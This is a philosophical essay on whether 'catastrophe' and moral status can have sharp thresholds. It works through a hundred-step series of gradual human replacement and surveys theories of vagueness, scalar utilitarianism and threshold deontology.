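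If the threshold for reversible decisions were 10%, the judge could find the exact step at which humanity crossed it. She would still have to explain why the definition used 10% instead of 12%, and why it measured decisions instead of happiness or knowledge. She would most naturally defend these choices by showing that futures below the line are much worse than futures above it. Greaves similarly argues, more generally, that anyone who replaces evaluative terms with descriptive ones relies on their own beliefs about which events are bad, and that people with different beliefs may find that the new definition leaves out something important. Greaves still thinks that adding descriptive conditions, such as permanence, can help focus attention on the most important cases.

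## Theories of vagueness and whether a moral line can be vague

Any definition of catastrophe a judge adopts will probably have a vague part, such as α or "realistically possible". Philosophers disagree about what vagueness is, so they also disagree about where catastrophe begins in the hundred-step series.

To compare their answers, suppose competent speakers all agree that humanity has not suffered a catastrophe at step 30, and that it has by step 60. An exact line could make any step from 31 to 60 the first catastrophic one. Each of these thirty possible lines is an admissible precisification, or way of making the word "catastrophe" exact. Nothing the judge can discover favours one of them over the others.

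### A line that nobody can find

Epistemicists, of whom the philosopher Timothy Williamson is the best-known modern example, think that vague words have sharp boundaries we cannot locate. If they are right, one step in the series is the first catastrophic one. Suppose it is step 46. Then the tolerance premise is false, because step 45 is not a catastrophe and step 46 is. On this view, every claim about the series is either true or false, and ordinary logic applies.

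Williamson thinks speakers' dispositions to use the word fix the boundary, although nobody could work out exactly how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemicists explain our ignorance of the boundary by saying that inexact knowledge needs a margin for error. The judge can know that a step is harmless only if the steps very close to it are harmless too. Step 45 fails this test, so if she calls it harmless, she is right by luck.

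Even supporters admit that the theory is hard to believe, since our use of language seems too loose to set the line at step 46 rather than step 47. Critics also ask what happens if speakers are exactly as reluctant to call step 45 a catastrophe as to deny that it is one. Williamson answers that a sentence is false unless something makes it true, so a tie in usage makes "step 45 is a catastrophe" false. This seems a strange way to settle a moral question, because the result depends on which word is basic. If our language had a basic word for a society that was still all right, and we described a catastrophe as the absence of that, the same tie would make step 45 a catastrophe.

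### True on every line

Supervaluationists, including Kit Fine (1975), think the meaning of a vague word leaves its boundary open. They count a sentence as true if it is true on every admissible precisification, or acceptable way of drawing the line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "Step 20 is a catastrophe" is false on all thirty lines, so it is false. "Step 45 is a catastrophe" is true on the fifteen lines that put the first catastrophic step somewhere from 31 to 45 and false on the other fifteen, so it is neither true nor false.

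On this theory the tolerance premise is false, although no particular step makes it false. "If step 45 is not a catastrophe, then step 46 is not" is true on twenty-nine lines and false only on the line where catastrophe begins at step 46, so it is neither true nor false, like every other conditional in the borderline region. But the tolerance premise, which says that one step never changes the verdict, is false on every line, because each line has a step that changes it.

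The main problem for supervaluationists is that they must also accept the sentence "some step is the first catastrophic one", which is true on all thirty lines, even though any sentence naming a particular step, such as "step 46 is the first", is true on at most one. We normally expect that if some step has a property, there is a particular step that has it. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require it to be true of a particular step that it came first, and there is no such step. In practice, both they and the epistemicists would tell the judge that there is a first catastrophic step but refuse to name it, the epistemicists because the answer is hidden and the supervaluationists because no particular step is the answer.

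Williamson points out a further difficulty with the word "definitely". If "step 45 is a catastrophe" were true, it would be true on every line, so "step 45 is definitely a catastrophe" follows from it. Ordinarily we could then assert "if step 45 is a catastrophe, then it is definitely a catastrophe". But this conditional is not true, because on the line that begins at step 40, step 45 is a catastrophe without definitely being one. So we can no longer reliably suppose one claim, derive another and assert the conditional. Rosanna Keefe, who defends supervaluationism, accepts its oddities because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

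### Truth that fades

Degree theorists think truth comes in degrees, from 0 to 1. Here, "step *n* is not a catastrophe" is completely true at step 30, loses 1/30 of its truth with each further step, is half true at step 45, and is completely false at step 60.

There are several rules for working out the truth of a conditional. On a common one, from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional falls short of complete truth by however much truth is lost between its first part and its second:

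truth of "if step *n* is harmless, step *n* + 1 is harmless" = 1 − 1/30 ≈ 0.967

This explains very well why the tolerance premise is tempting. Every instance of it is almost completely true, and we tend to treat almost true claims as true. But each inference can lose a little truth, and the losses add up. If the judge starts from the completely true claim that step 30 is harmless, she reaches a claim that is only 0.667 true after ten inferences, and one that is not true at all after thirty.

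The theory has odd consequences for compound sentences. By the usual rules, an "or" sentence is as true as its truer part, and an "and" sentence is as true as its less true part. So "step 45 is a catastrophe or it is not" and "step 45 is a catastrophe and it is not" are both half true, although the first sounds like a truism and the second like a contradiction. Dorothy Edgington's version keeps classical logic, but it has to give up the idea that how true a compound is depends only on how true its parts are.

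It is also unclear where the numbers come from. Nothing about step 45 seems to make 0.5 the correct value rather than 0.48. Critics add that some pairs of sentences cannot be ranked by how true they are. One reddish patch might be closer to pure red in hue and another closer in brightness, and there may be no fact about which one it is truer to call red. The same problem arises if we compare the edited descendants, whose minds have changed, with the comfortable dependants, who have lost control of their institutions. A single scale of truth would have to rank every stage of one story against every stage of the other.

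### A line that moves with the judge

Contextualists think that the boundary of a vague word shifts with the situation in which somebody uses it. Diana Raffman's 1994 version concerns the forced march, in which an examiner takes the judge through the series one step at a time. Suppose the judge says "no catastrophe" up to step 49 and switches at step 50. Raffman hypothesizes that the judge's standards change at that moment, much as a drawing of a duck can suddenly look like a rabbit. If the examiner then went back to steps 49, 48 and 47, the judge would call them catastrophes too, although she had just said they were not.

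The judge therefore never treats two neighbouring steps differently by the same standards. This would explain why the tolerance premise seems true, since any two neighbours get the same verdict when she considers them together. But the paradoxical argument works only if all hundred verdicts hold at once, and no single set of standards supports them all. Delia Graff Fara, an epistemicist, gave a related explanation based on our interests. When someone choosing a cherry tree for the yard compares two of almost the same height, telling them apart is more trouble than it is worth, so the boundary of "tall" is never between the two she is comparing.

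One objection to Raffman's account is that it explains how people behave on a forced march but not the original paradox, which concerns the steps themselves and would arise even if nobody judged them. The objection is especially strong for a moral word. If one examiner starts at step 0 and another at step 100, their judges might give opposite verdicts on step 45, and both could be speaking truly. That would be acceptable for "tall", but it is harder to accept that whether the people at step 45 have suffered a catastrophe depends on where an examiner began. A contextualist can reply that only the application of the word has shifted, and that what happened to those people is the same. This is correct, but it implies that the judge should care about what happened to them rather than whether the word applies.

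Raffman later developed a different theory, on which a vague word has several permissible stopping places even within a single context. One judge could stop saying "harmless" at step 38 and another at step 52 without either being mistaken. Every permissible way of using the word stops somewhere, so the tolerance premise is false on all of them. But each stopping place is arbitrary, so none counts as the word's boundary. The theory is a convincing description of how people use vague words, but a judge can't use it to settle whether step 45 is a catastrophe, because she may permissibly say that it is or that it isn't.

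### Vagueness about vagueness

The example assumes that the borderline cases begin immediately after step 30. But the first borderline case is no easier to find than the first catastrophe. If step 30 is clearly harmless, it seems that step 31, which is almost identical, must be clearly harmless too. We can repeat this reasoning to build a new sorites argument that step 60 is clearly harmless. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, because the words we use to describe vagueness, such as "borderline" and "clearly", are themselves vague.

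Sharp boundaries are most awkward for theories that were supposed to avoid them. Supervaluationists seem to have replaced one exact boundary with two. "Step *n* is a catastrophe" is false on every acceptable way of drawing the line up to step 30, and true on every acceptable way from step 60 on, so there are exact boundaries between steps 30 and 31 and between steps 59 and 60. Degree theorists have a similar problem, since "step *n* is harmless" is completely true at step 30 but not completely true at step 31.

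One response is that it is vague which precisifications are admissible and which sentences are completely true. Michael Tye, who recognises three truth values instead of a continuous scale, accepts that the language in which he states his theory is vague. This may be accurate, but then the theory uses vagueness to explain vagueness. Mark Sainsbury denies that vague words have boundaries at all. He suggests that falling under a vague word is more like being attracted to a magnetic pole than fitting into a pigeonhole.

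Epistemicists can explain higher-order vagueness as ignorance about what we know. Suppose again that step 46 is the first catastrophic one, and that the judge can know a step is harmless only if the next fifteen are harmless as well. Then she can know this of steps 0 to 30. To know that she knows it, she needs the same margin again, so she has this second level of knowledge only for steps 0 to 15. She has a third level only at step 0, and she never has a fourth. So at step 0, the present, she knows that humanity has not suffered the catastrophe, but she cannot know that she knows that she knows that she knows it. This sounds absurd, but it may not matter, since we rarely need so many levels of knowledge.

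### Empty questions

Derek Parfit thought that some borderline cases should not puzzle us. *Sorites on What Matters* (Pummer 2022) retells his most famous example, the Combined Spectrum. Derek walks into an operating room, and somebody walks out a minute later. In between, a scientist flips some of a hundred switches. Each additional switch slightly weakens the psychological and physical connections between Derek and the person who leaves. That person is Derek if she flips one switch, and someone else, called Greta, if she flips all hundred.

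Parfit, a reductionist about personal identity, held that being the same person just consists in having enough connections of this kind. Suppose the scientist flips 45 switches, and we know exactly which memories, traits and bodily features survive. We might still ask whether the person who leaves is Derek. Parfit thought this question was empty, because there is only one possible outcome, and "it is Derek" and "it is not Derek" are two ways of describing it. We could make "same person" precise by stipulating that Derek survives up to 50 switches. But Parfit said that since this choice would be arbitrary, it "cannot justify any claim about what matters".

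Many people find this impossible to believe about themselves but much easier to believe about countries. If we know that a country has lost some territory, gained some citizens and changed its constitution, we can still wonder whether it is the same country, but few of us think there is a further fact to discover.

Many questions about replacement seem to be empty in this way. Once we know everything about the genes, minds and customs of the edited descendants at step 45, whether they are still human may only be a question of how to describe them. The same could be true of whether a loss is an "existential catastrophe" as Greaves defines it. If 60% of expected value is gone, and both 50% and 90% are reasonable values for α, then "this is an existential catastrophe" and "this is not" describe the same loss.

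Pummer is sympathetic to Parfit's treatment of heaps but denies that it applies to value. He considers a series of populations in which the number of people rises enormously at each step while their quality of life falls slightly, and asks whether each could be better than the first. He argues that being better than the first population cannot just consist in having a quality of life close enough to that of the first, so "better" and "not better" are different ways for things to be. Pummer allows that it might be indeterminate which is actual, just as it might be indeterminate today whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow, even though a battle and a day of peace are different outcomes.

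If he is right, the judge has to separate whether to call step 45 a catastrophe from whether it is worse than step 0. The first may be a question about words, but the second is about the world, and we do not answer it by choosing a value for α.

One might object that comparisons are often vague too. In Dougherty's example, Alfred has 1,000 hairs spread across his head, while Bert has 1,500 clustered directly above his ears. It seems vague which of them is balder. Comparisons of value may be similar. In *Vague Comparisons*, Constantinescu (2016) gives the example of a dispute about whether poetry or prose is the greater form of literature. He defends John Broome's proposal that such comparisons are hard because they are vague.

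Pummer could accept all of this and still insist that vague comparisons of value leave open what the world is like, whereas vague comparisons of baldness do not. The disagreement is about whether "better" describes anything beyond the features we base it on. Once we know where every hair is, we know everything about how bald Alfred and Bert are. Someone who thinks "better" is only a rough summary of welfare, freedom, knowledge and so on could say the same about value. But most people who argue about whether the comfortable dependants are worse off than we are do not seem to think they are arguing about how to summarise such features.

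### A possible sharp edge inside the series

Consciousness is a possible exception to Parfit's treatment, because it may have a sharp boundary even when everything else changes gradually. When an anaesthetist slowly puts a patient to sleep, it may be hard to say when the patient loses consciousness, but Pummer thinks that at each moment, intuitively, either there is something it is like to be her or there is not. Her being conscious and her being unconscious are different possibilities, even if her behaviour is the same in both.

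Suppose each generation of successors has slightly more artificial circuitry in its brains than the last, and the circuitry cannot support experience without help from the remaining neurons. Then there might be a first generation that feels nothing, perhaps generation 52. No one would have chosen where this line falls, and it might be impossible to find, since generation 52 could talk about feelings just as generation 51 did. But for anyone who thinks only conscious lives have value, it would be the most important line in the series.

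This sharp line depends on everyone changing together. If individuals lost consciousness at different steps, each might have an exact last moment of experience while the conscious share of the population fell smoothly from 100% to zero. The judge would then have a sharp line for each person but none for humanity as a whole. Experience could also become poorer before it disappeared, losing colour, then sound, then most emotion. Even if the line between some experience and none is sharp, the line between a rich inner life and a poor one probably is not.

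The evidence that consciousness has a sharp boundary is also mostly intuition. We find it hard to imagine a state that is neither conscious nor unconscious, but people who reject Parfit's view have the same difficulty imagining someone who is neither Derek nor not Derek.

### Whether morality itself could be vague

The apple Kidd's Orange Red is between red and orange in colour. In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016), Schoenfield remarks that even a great lover of apples is unlikely to lie awake wondering whether it is really red. Borderline moral cases are different. A father watching his two-year-old daughter in a park may look away for one second but not for five minutes. If he wonders whether he may look away for thirty seconds, he does not seem to be wondering what a word means.

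Schoenfield argues that if robust moral realism is true and there is moral vagueness, then that vagueness is "ontic", meaning that it belongs to the world and would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language. Robust realists think that moral properties are part of the basic structure of reality and do not depend on how we think about them. Schoenfield argues by elimination, trying to show that realists cannot explain moral vagueness by our language or our ignorance.

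Schoenfield's argument against the linguistic explanation begins with an imaginary community that applies "permissible" to slightly more cases than we do. Its members readily say that the father may look away for fifty seconds, and we readily deny it. She asks whether their sentence is true when they say it.

If the vagueness of "permissible" comes from how people use the word, then small differences in usage change what it refers to. She gives the example of a couple agonising over whether it is permissible to end a pregnancy at 150 days. A linguistic anthropologist gives them data on how their community uses "permissible". They find that the abortion is permissible on every way of making the word precise that fits the data, and they are relieved. But data about usage do not seem able to settle what they were worried about.

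If the other community's sentence is false, something other than usage must fix the meaning of "permissible". This could be a moral property so fundamental that it attracts the word like a magnet, even when people apply the word slightly differently. But if a single exact property attracts the word, then the word has an exact meaning and its vagueness is not linguistic. If several exact properties attract it equally, and usage determines which properties those are, the anthropologist's folders become relevant again.

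Dougherty notes that the anthropologist is also a problem for epistemicists like Williamson, who think usage fixes the boundary. Another common objection is that moral facts should be able to guide action, which unknowable facts cannot do. Hawthorne (2022) argues in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* that several recent arguments against epistemicism about morality fail.

The anthropologist's visit seems less absurd for some words in the hundred-step series than for others. If people at step 44 are debating whether they have suffered an existential catastrophe, and the folders show that speakers reserve the phrase for losses beyond step 50, that is a good reason to stop using it about step 44. But if they are debating whether they may let the process continue, the folders should make no difference. So a judge could accept a linguistic theory of the word "catastrophe" and still reject one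 for "permissible".

### Objections to vagueness in the world

Schoenfield offers no positive defence of ontic vagueness. She says that readers who find it incredible can treat her argument as a reason to doubt either moral realism or moral vagueness. According to Keil (2013), in *Introduction*, the conventional view is that all vagueness lies in how we represent things, and Bertrand Russell, Michael Dummett, Gareth Evans and David Lewis all argued that ontic vagueness is unintelligible. A growing minority defends it. Elizabeth Barnes and Robert Williams have proposed an ontic theory that uses possible worlds. *How Barnes and Williams have failed to present an intelligible ontic theory* (2015) objects that these worlds are only sets of sentences, so someone who locates vagueness in language could accept all of the theory.

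*Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019) defends linguistic explanations directly. It argues that Schoenfield wrongly assumes linguistic data could settle a morally indeterminate case. One reason to agree is that if usage left open whether step 45 was permissible, an accurate survey would show only that it was open, and the couple would have been as uncertain at dawn as the night before. However, this does not fully answer Schoenfield, because her couple did not know whether their case was indeterminate, and they could still have learned from the folders that it was not.

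Expressivists think that moral judgements are attitudes more like approval or opposition than beliefs about facts, so they can look for vagueness in our attitudes. Dougherty suggests that judging an act indeterminately wrong might be a kind of ambivalence. Someone judging the situation at step 45 would be partly inclined to oppose what is happening and partly to accept it. But people can also feel torn about cases that they do not regard as borderline, so ambivalence alone does not seem enough to explain vagueness. Baima (2014) argues that theories that treat moral judgements as beliefs can explain ethical vagueness but expressivism cannot.

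Constantinescu (2013), in *Moral Vagueness*, presents a dilemma for non-naturalists, who think that moral properties are real and cannot be reduced to natural ones. Some non-naturalists use vagueness to defend their view. They argue that people may disagree endlessly about a moral question because it has no determinate answer, not because there are no moral facts. Constantinescu replies that non-naturalists face problems whether or not they accept that moral properties are themselves vague.

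His example is a psychotherapist who has promised to spend Saturday with his family when a desperate patient calls. Clearly he may leave for one hour and may not leave for eight, but two hours is a borderline case. If permissibility itself is vague, perhaps speakers' conventions help determine what is permissible in borderline cases. But non-naturalists hold that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. They might allow convention to matter only in borderline cases, but whether a case is borderline varies with the comparison we make. A donor who is a borderline case of generosity compared with his neighbours is clearly not generous compared with the philosopher Peter Singer. The same natural facts would then be enough to fix the moral facts in one context but not in another. This conflicts with supervenience, the principle that there can be no moral difference without a natural difference.

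Permissibility might instead be vague because it covers an open-ended range of cases, as "blue" covers many shades. In Asgeirsson's summary, Constantinescu objects that nothing seems to unite all the natural facts that could make an act permissible, so it is unclear how they could constitute one real property. Asgeirsson replies that this difficulty comes from the number of different considerations that bear on permissibility, and would arise even if none of them were vague.

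If moral properties are instead perfectly sharp, there is an exact second at which the therapist's absence becomes wrong, and he could never discover it. Non-naturalists also tend to think that moral facts by their nature give us reasons to act, and a fact no one could know seems poorly suited to that. Constantinescu concedes that these problems may be solvable, but they show that a non-naturalist cannot simply call step 45 a borderline case and leave the explanation to philosophers of language.

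### Hypersensitivity

Another worry about a moral line is how much changes when we cross it. Pummer calls it "hypersensitivity" when two things barely differ in one respect and, purely because of that, differ enormously in another. One of his examples is a person who deserves hell instead of heaven only because she uttered one more mild obscenity. Another is a life radically better than an otherwise identical one because it contains one fewer stubbed toe. He considers such implications a serious problem for any moral theory, and uses the idea mainly against attempts to block certain arguments about population.

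Sharp cutoffs often don't involve hypersensitivity. Sometimes the cutoff is part of what the property is. A pile of 99 grains gains the property of having at least a hundred grains when one more is added. Similarly, in the series that loses 2% of its remaining value at each step, step 35 takes the total loss past half. That step adds only about one percentage point to the loss, but having lost more than half is only a matter of how large the loss is.

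In other cases people create the cutoff. A citizen may vote on her eighteenth birthday but not the day before. Pummer argues that most of this difference in her rights comes from the law rather than from the extra day. A treaty that required humans to approve at least half of all major decisions would create a similar legal cutoff in the hundred-step series. Any sanctions for crossing it would come from the treaty, not from the loss of one decision.

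A slight change can also trigger larger ones. Removing the top brick from a building may disturb nothing else, but removing one from the middle can bring the building down. Replacing the last engineer who knows how to shut down an automated power grid might be like removing a middle brick, because it could allow a chain of events that leaves everyone without control over their institutions. The catastrophe would then depend on that whole chain.

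A case shows hypersensitivity only if none of these explanations applies. Suppose steps 45 and 46 differ only in that one person out of ten billion has a slightly duller afternoon, with no further effects and no relevant law. If humanity's situation were tolerable at step 45 and horrifying at step 46, its value would be hypersensitive to that small difference.

Words like "slight" and "radical" are vague, so Pummer also gives a comparative definition. If one kind of difference is no greater than another, there is some hypersensitivity when a single difference of the first kind affects value at least as much as any number of differences of the second kind could together. For example, one person's slightly duller afternoon is a smaller difference than the existence of an additional person with a good life. Value would be hypersensitive if the duller afternoon could lower the value of the world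 by as much as any number of additional good lives could raise it. The smaller the first difference is compared with the second, the greater the hypersensitivity.

Theories of vagueness do not remove this problem. Pummer compares it to a hundred possible worlds that are exactly alike in their natural facts, of which ninety-nine are very good and one is not good at all. Adding that it is indeterminate which world is the exception would not make this any more plausible. Similarly, if each of the thirty admissible lines in the hundred-step series marked a sudden collapse in value, supervaluationists could avoid naming an arbitrary place for the collapse, but they would still have to say it was true that value suddenly collapsed somewhere between steps 30 and 60.

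The series need not contain any such collapse. If value falls a little at each step and "catastrophe" is our word for a large total loss, then crossing the line makes little difference to value, just as a pile that barely counts as a heap is hardly bigger than one that barely fails to. The line then matters less than the word suggests. Dougherty makes a similar point about permissibility. If we learned that the difference between permissibly and impermissibly ending a human life could depend on a microscopic change in an embryo, we might reconsider our tendency to think that the difference is morally huge.

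Consciousness is harder to classify. If successors at step 51 had rich and happy lives, and one tiny change to their circuitry left those at step 52 feeling nothing, that change would seem to have made an enormous difference to value. But it might work like removing a middle brick, by stopping a process that involved the whole brain. Or experience might already have faded so far by step 51 that little value was left to lose.

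## Whether moral concern should be continuous or have thresholds

On the scalar view, moral assessment comes in degrees and needs no cutoff. If each step in the hundred-step series destroys a little value, we could add up what humanity has lost without finding the step where catastrophe begins. People who hold the threshold view think this total leaves something out, because some moral verdicts change in kind once a quantity passes a certain point.

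### Measuring the loss and dropping the line

Alastair Norcross defends a scalar form of utilitarianism, the theory that we should judge acts by how much good they do. Most utilitarians call an act right if no available alternative would do more good, and wrong otherwise, while some require only "enough" good. In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, Norcross (2006) rejects both versions because each attaches importance to crossing a line as well as to the good that people do.

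Suppose Smith and Jones each have a duty to give $10,000 to charity. Smith is wavering between $9,000 and $10,000, and Jones between $7,999 and $9,000. Only Smith's choice determines whether he fulfills his duty, but Jones's choice makes a difference of $1,001 to people who need the money, and Smith's makes a difference of $1,000. If we had time to talk to only one of them, Norcross thinks no utilitarian would consider it more important to persuade Smith.

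The same reasoning applies to replacement. Suppose everyone agrees that catastrophe begins at step 46, and two societies are going through the series. One is about to move from step 45 to step 46. The other is about to move from step 70 to step 71, which would harm its people slightly more. If we could help only one, a scalar theorist would help the society at step 70, although the other is about to cross the threshold into catastrophe.

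Norcross thinks that any line between right and wrong is as conventional as giving medals to the first three runners in a race. He accepts that there is a real line between good and bad worlds, since the experiences in a world can be better or worse on balance than no experience. But he denies that crossing it has special importance. Suppose a god called Bart is choosing between creating a world worth +1 and one worth −1, while a god called Lisa is choosing between +1 and +1 billion. Norcross's view is that anyone who could speak to only one of them should speak to Lisa. So even if the successors' lives became bad on balance at some exact step, that step might matter less than many others.

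Derek Parfit took a similar attitude to personal identity. He thought that psychological connections, not identity, matter in survival, and that our concern for our own distant future could reasonably weaken as those connections do. We could treat humanity the same way, by asking how much of what mattered at step 0 is still there at step 60 rather than whether the people at step 60 are still "us".

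This offers a simple answer to the sorites argument. The judge faced a paradox because the verdict "catastrophe" cannot change by a small amount. If she instead considers how much humanity has lost, she can accept that one small step makes only a small difference, and no paradox follows.

The answer works only if she can measure losses well enough to add them. People who disagree about whether comfort makes up for lost self-government will reach different totals, and each total may be rough. But anyone who wants to set a threshold on the scale of loss needs the same measurements and must also decide where to draw the line.

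### Duties, rights and prohibitions

The need for yes-or-no decisions is an obvious objection to continuous moral concern, but it does not yet show that we need a moral threshold. Suppose a member of parliament at step 44 must vote either for or against letting machines appoint judges. She can work out which result would be better and vote for it, without deciding whether the other vote would be forbidden.

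The objection is more serious when people hold one another to obligations. A citizen who loses her right to vote wants to say that parliament may not do this to her, not just that a different law would have been somewhat better. Promises, punishments and apologies also seem to require a distinction between what people had to do and what would merely have been good.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that calling an act "required" gives us information that a ranking does not, namely that the reasons for the act are decisive, so anyone who fails to do it has made a moral mistake. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that we would still need to know what counts as conforming perfectly to morality. If it means always acting on the strongest balance of reasons, only the best available act is ever right, and Norcross's arguments against that standard apply again.

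One of those arguments is about a utilitarian who wakes up with a hangover. Yesterday she faced two decisions, each between two options. In the first, the better option would do 10 units more good than the worse one and was the best act available. In the second, the better option would do 11 units more good than the worse one, but she had already ruled out a still better act that was available. She remembers that a friend talked her into the better option in only one of the decisions, but not which. Norcross thinks she should hope it was the second, even though she would then have done the right thing in neither. If so, a utilitarian should not care about rightness as such even in her own case.

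Norcross thinks there is no single property of rightness. His 2020 book *Morality by degrees* combines the scalar approach with an account of how words such as "right" and "harm" work in conversation. On this account, people who call an act right are comparing it with an alternative set by the conversation. One uncomfortable result is that two admirers of Ayn Rand who discuss her novels while children drown nearby might truthfully call their behaviour "permissible", if the standard in their conversation is low enough. Norcross replies that it would still be far better to save the children, and far better to have conversations with higher standards. Similarly, people at step 60 could truthfully call their situation "acceptable" by comparing it with step 90, but we would learn very little from this about how much they had lost.

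Mason (2025), in *Degrees and demands*, argues that morality does make demands, but sometimes in degrees. In an example of hers that Norcross discusses, a doctor may only advise an adult who refuses life-saving treatment, but must save a child whose parents refuse it. Norcross thinks the reasons to save the child are just much stronger. He adds that talk of demands may still be worth keeping, because societies that blame people for ignoring such reasons probably do better than those that do not. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, keeps the words "right" and "wrong" at the basic level of the theory but treats both as matters of degree. Lawlor (2009), by contrast, argues that a threshold on a continuous scale need not be arbitrary and that abolishing "ought" would make morality a worse guide to action.

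Norcross has good answers to other consequentialists, but he concedes that his argument has less force against people who think some acts are wrong in themselves. Killing, lying and breaking a promise do not usually come in degrees, so a step in the series can wrong somebody fully even if it hardly changes the total value. Suppose society moves from step 30 to step 31 when officials forge one village's consent to giving up its council. Humanity has lost almost nothing, but the villagers have been fully wronged, and even an accurate running total of lost value would not record this.

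### The line around moral status

Many people believe in a threshold for moral status. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Clarke and Savulescu (2021) write in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* that most people think ordinary adult humans all have "full" moral status and other animals have less. Philosophers have proposed various mental capacities as the basis for full status, including self-awareness, planning for the future and the ability to care. Clarke and Savulescu think uploads, cyborgs and posthumans could turn out to have lower or higher status than ours.

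The threshold cannot simply be the boundary of our species. Jeff McMahan imagines a "superchimp", a chimpanzee that acquires the mental abilities of a ten-year-old child. Intuitively, it deserves the same status as the child. But if status depends on mental abilities, beings could cross the threshold in either direction during the series. Simple machines might gradually become our equals, while the comfortable dependants, whose mental capacities eventually decline, might gradually stop being the equals of people at step 0.

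Moral status might also vary in more than one way. Timmer's *On the idea of degrees of moral status* distinguishes how strongly we must protect a being's rights and interests from which rights and interests count at all. The dependants at step 85 might have the same claim not to suffer as we do, but no claim to govern themselves.

Ebert (2018) objects in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism* that a line based on mental capacities will always be arbitrary, and that it makes a very large moral difference depend on an insignificant factual one, which is a case of what Pummer calls hypersensitivity. McMahan describes the gap between beings above and below the line as a chasm, and suggested giving beings near the line an intermediate status. Ebert argues that this does not solve the problem. An obvious reason is that an intermediate status needs its own upper and lower boundaries.

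Floris and Timmer (2025), in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, state the objection more precisely. If beings need a sufficient degree of some property to have moral status, then there is a degree *x* that is enough and a slightly lower degree, *x* − 1, that is not. Nothing seems to justify treating beings at *x* so differently from beings at *x* − 1. This objection arises even if everyone agrees on the relevant property, such as autonomy. It is distinct from the objection that differences in autonomy matter below the threshold but are ignored above it.

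### Whether it helps to call the line vague

Philosophers including Allan Buchanan, Ian Carter and Thomas Christiano reply that the threshold for moral status is only vague, and that its borderline cases should not trouble us. The right minimum voting age is similarly vague. Everyone agrees that three would be too low and thirty too high, and with some thought we could narrow the range to a few years.

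Floris and Timmer think this reply confuses two problems. A threshold is vague if some cases would remain borderline even to someone who knew everything about the beings in question. It is arbitrary if we lack sufficient reason to put it at one degree instead of another. We could respond to vagueness by giving unclear cases the benefit of the doubt. This does not help with arbitrariness, because the problem lies in the theory and not in how we apply it.

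They also argue that a vague threshold is still arbitrary. The range of unclear cases must end somewhere, or it would cover the whole scale. Two nearly identical beings can therefore fall on opposite sides of its edge, one with uncertain moral status and the other with none. Whether vagueness is acceptable also depends on the stakes. A vague word like "dark" works well enough for telling a child when to come home, but a vague threshold is harder to accept when it determines whose interests may count for almost nothing.

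Philosophers who accept higher-order vagueness would dispute the argument about edges. The argument about stakes seems stronger. Even if there is no sharp line, people who believe in a chasm still have to treat some beings as if they were on one side of it and very similar beings as if they were on the other.

Floris and Timmer also reject basing moral status on an all-or-nothing property. Temperature varies by degree, yet an engine either overheats or does not, and water either freezes or does not. Laws of nature explain why these changes happen at the temperatures they do, and an exam has its pass mark because somebody chose it. No law of nature sets a threshold for "moral personhood", and leaving it to convention would allow a society to define its victims out of moral consideration. Properties such as being alive seem more promising, but we would still have to say which simpler abilities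 they require. It is not obvious, for example, whether a living thing must be able to reproduce.

The other option is to say that any degree of the property is enough. Kagan thinks that a being with any autonomy has some moral standing, and that more autonomy brings stronger rights. Floris and Timmer reply that we have no clear account of where minimal autonomy begins. Even if we did, we would face an unwelcome choice. If stronger autonomy brings stronger rights, some human adults have stronger rights than others. If every degree counts equally, we have to accept as our equal Richard Arneson's imagined creature, which three times in its life sets itself a simple goal, such as eating lunch now.

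### A moderate discontinuity

Floris and Timmer conclude that theories of moral status need thresholds and that these thresholds are bound to be arbitrary. Their solution, the moderate discontinuity view, is to make less depend on them. It consists of two claims:

- Crossing the threshold makes only a moderate difference to the status of beings close to it.
- If two beings on opposite sides differ greatly in status, this is because of their distance from the threshold.

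They illustrate the view with a scale from 0 to 10 for some status-conferring property, with the threshold at 5. A dolphin has the property to degree 4, and a three-year-old child to degree 6. On a view with a strong discontinuity, the dolphin has a moral status of 4 and the child 10. But if there is no good reason to put the threshold at 5 instead of 4 or 6, there is no good reason to exclude the dolphin, and the child's interests should not count for much more than the dolphin's. A large difference in status between a mouse and an adult human is easier to justify, because they are much further from the threshold, on opposite sides.

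On this view, status above the threshold might keep rising, jump a little and then stay level, or level off without a jump. But Floris and Timmer argue that no version lets us believe both that all persons are equals and that persons are far superior to other animals. If the adult's status is far above the dolphin's, it is also above the child's. They keep the belief in equality and give up the belief in superiority.

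Someone who is very confident of human superiority could reverse the argument and conclude that thresholds must be able to mark large jumps in moral concern. It is also unclear why an arbitrary line should mark even a moderate jump. Floris and Timmer's best answer is that without thresholds we would lose equality, but this explains only why we want a threshold, not why one exists.

Still, the view suggests a sensible way to treat the word "catastrophe", as marking a line that adds some further loss to a mostly gradual one. Suppose the series starts at 100 points and each step removes 0.9, but the fiftieth removes a further 10 because it crosses some recognised line, such as the last election that humans could decide. Step 10 is then worth 91 points and step 90 is worth 9. Of the 82-point difference, 72 points come from the gradual decline and 10 from crossing the line. A judge who put the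 line at step 45 instead would rate steps 45 to 49 10 points lower and every other step the same.

### Constraints that give way

Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even if they lead to a better outcome. In a 1989 article, the legal philosopher Michael Moore called himself a "threshold deontologist". Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* explains that, on this view, we may not torture one innocent person to save two or three others from torture, but we may, and perhaps must, if doing so would save enough people.

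Anthony Ellis used a series of cases to argue that any threshold at which murder becomes permissible would be arbitrary. In his example, terrorists will kill their hostages unless we murder somebody. In Act 1 we would murder one person to save one, in Act 2 one person to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is permissible, so murder must become permissible somewhere in between. Ellis argued that we have no common scale for finding that point, because murder is wrong in itself while rescue is valuable for its results.

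Some defenders of thresholds replace the single point with a range. Murder might be forbidden if it saves fewer than twenty people, optional if it saves between twenty and two hundred, and required if it saves more. This fits the uncertainty most of us feel about the middle cases, but it leaves two boundaries to justify instead of one.

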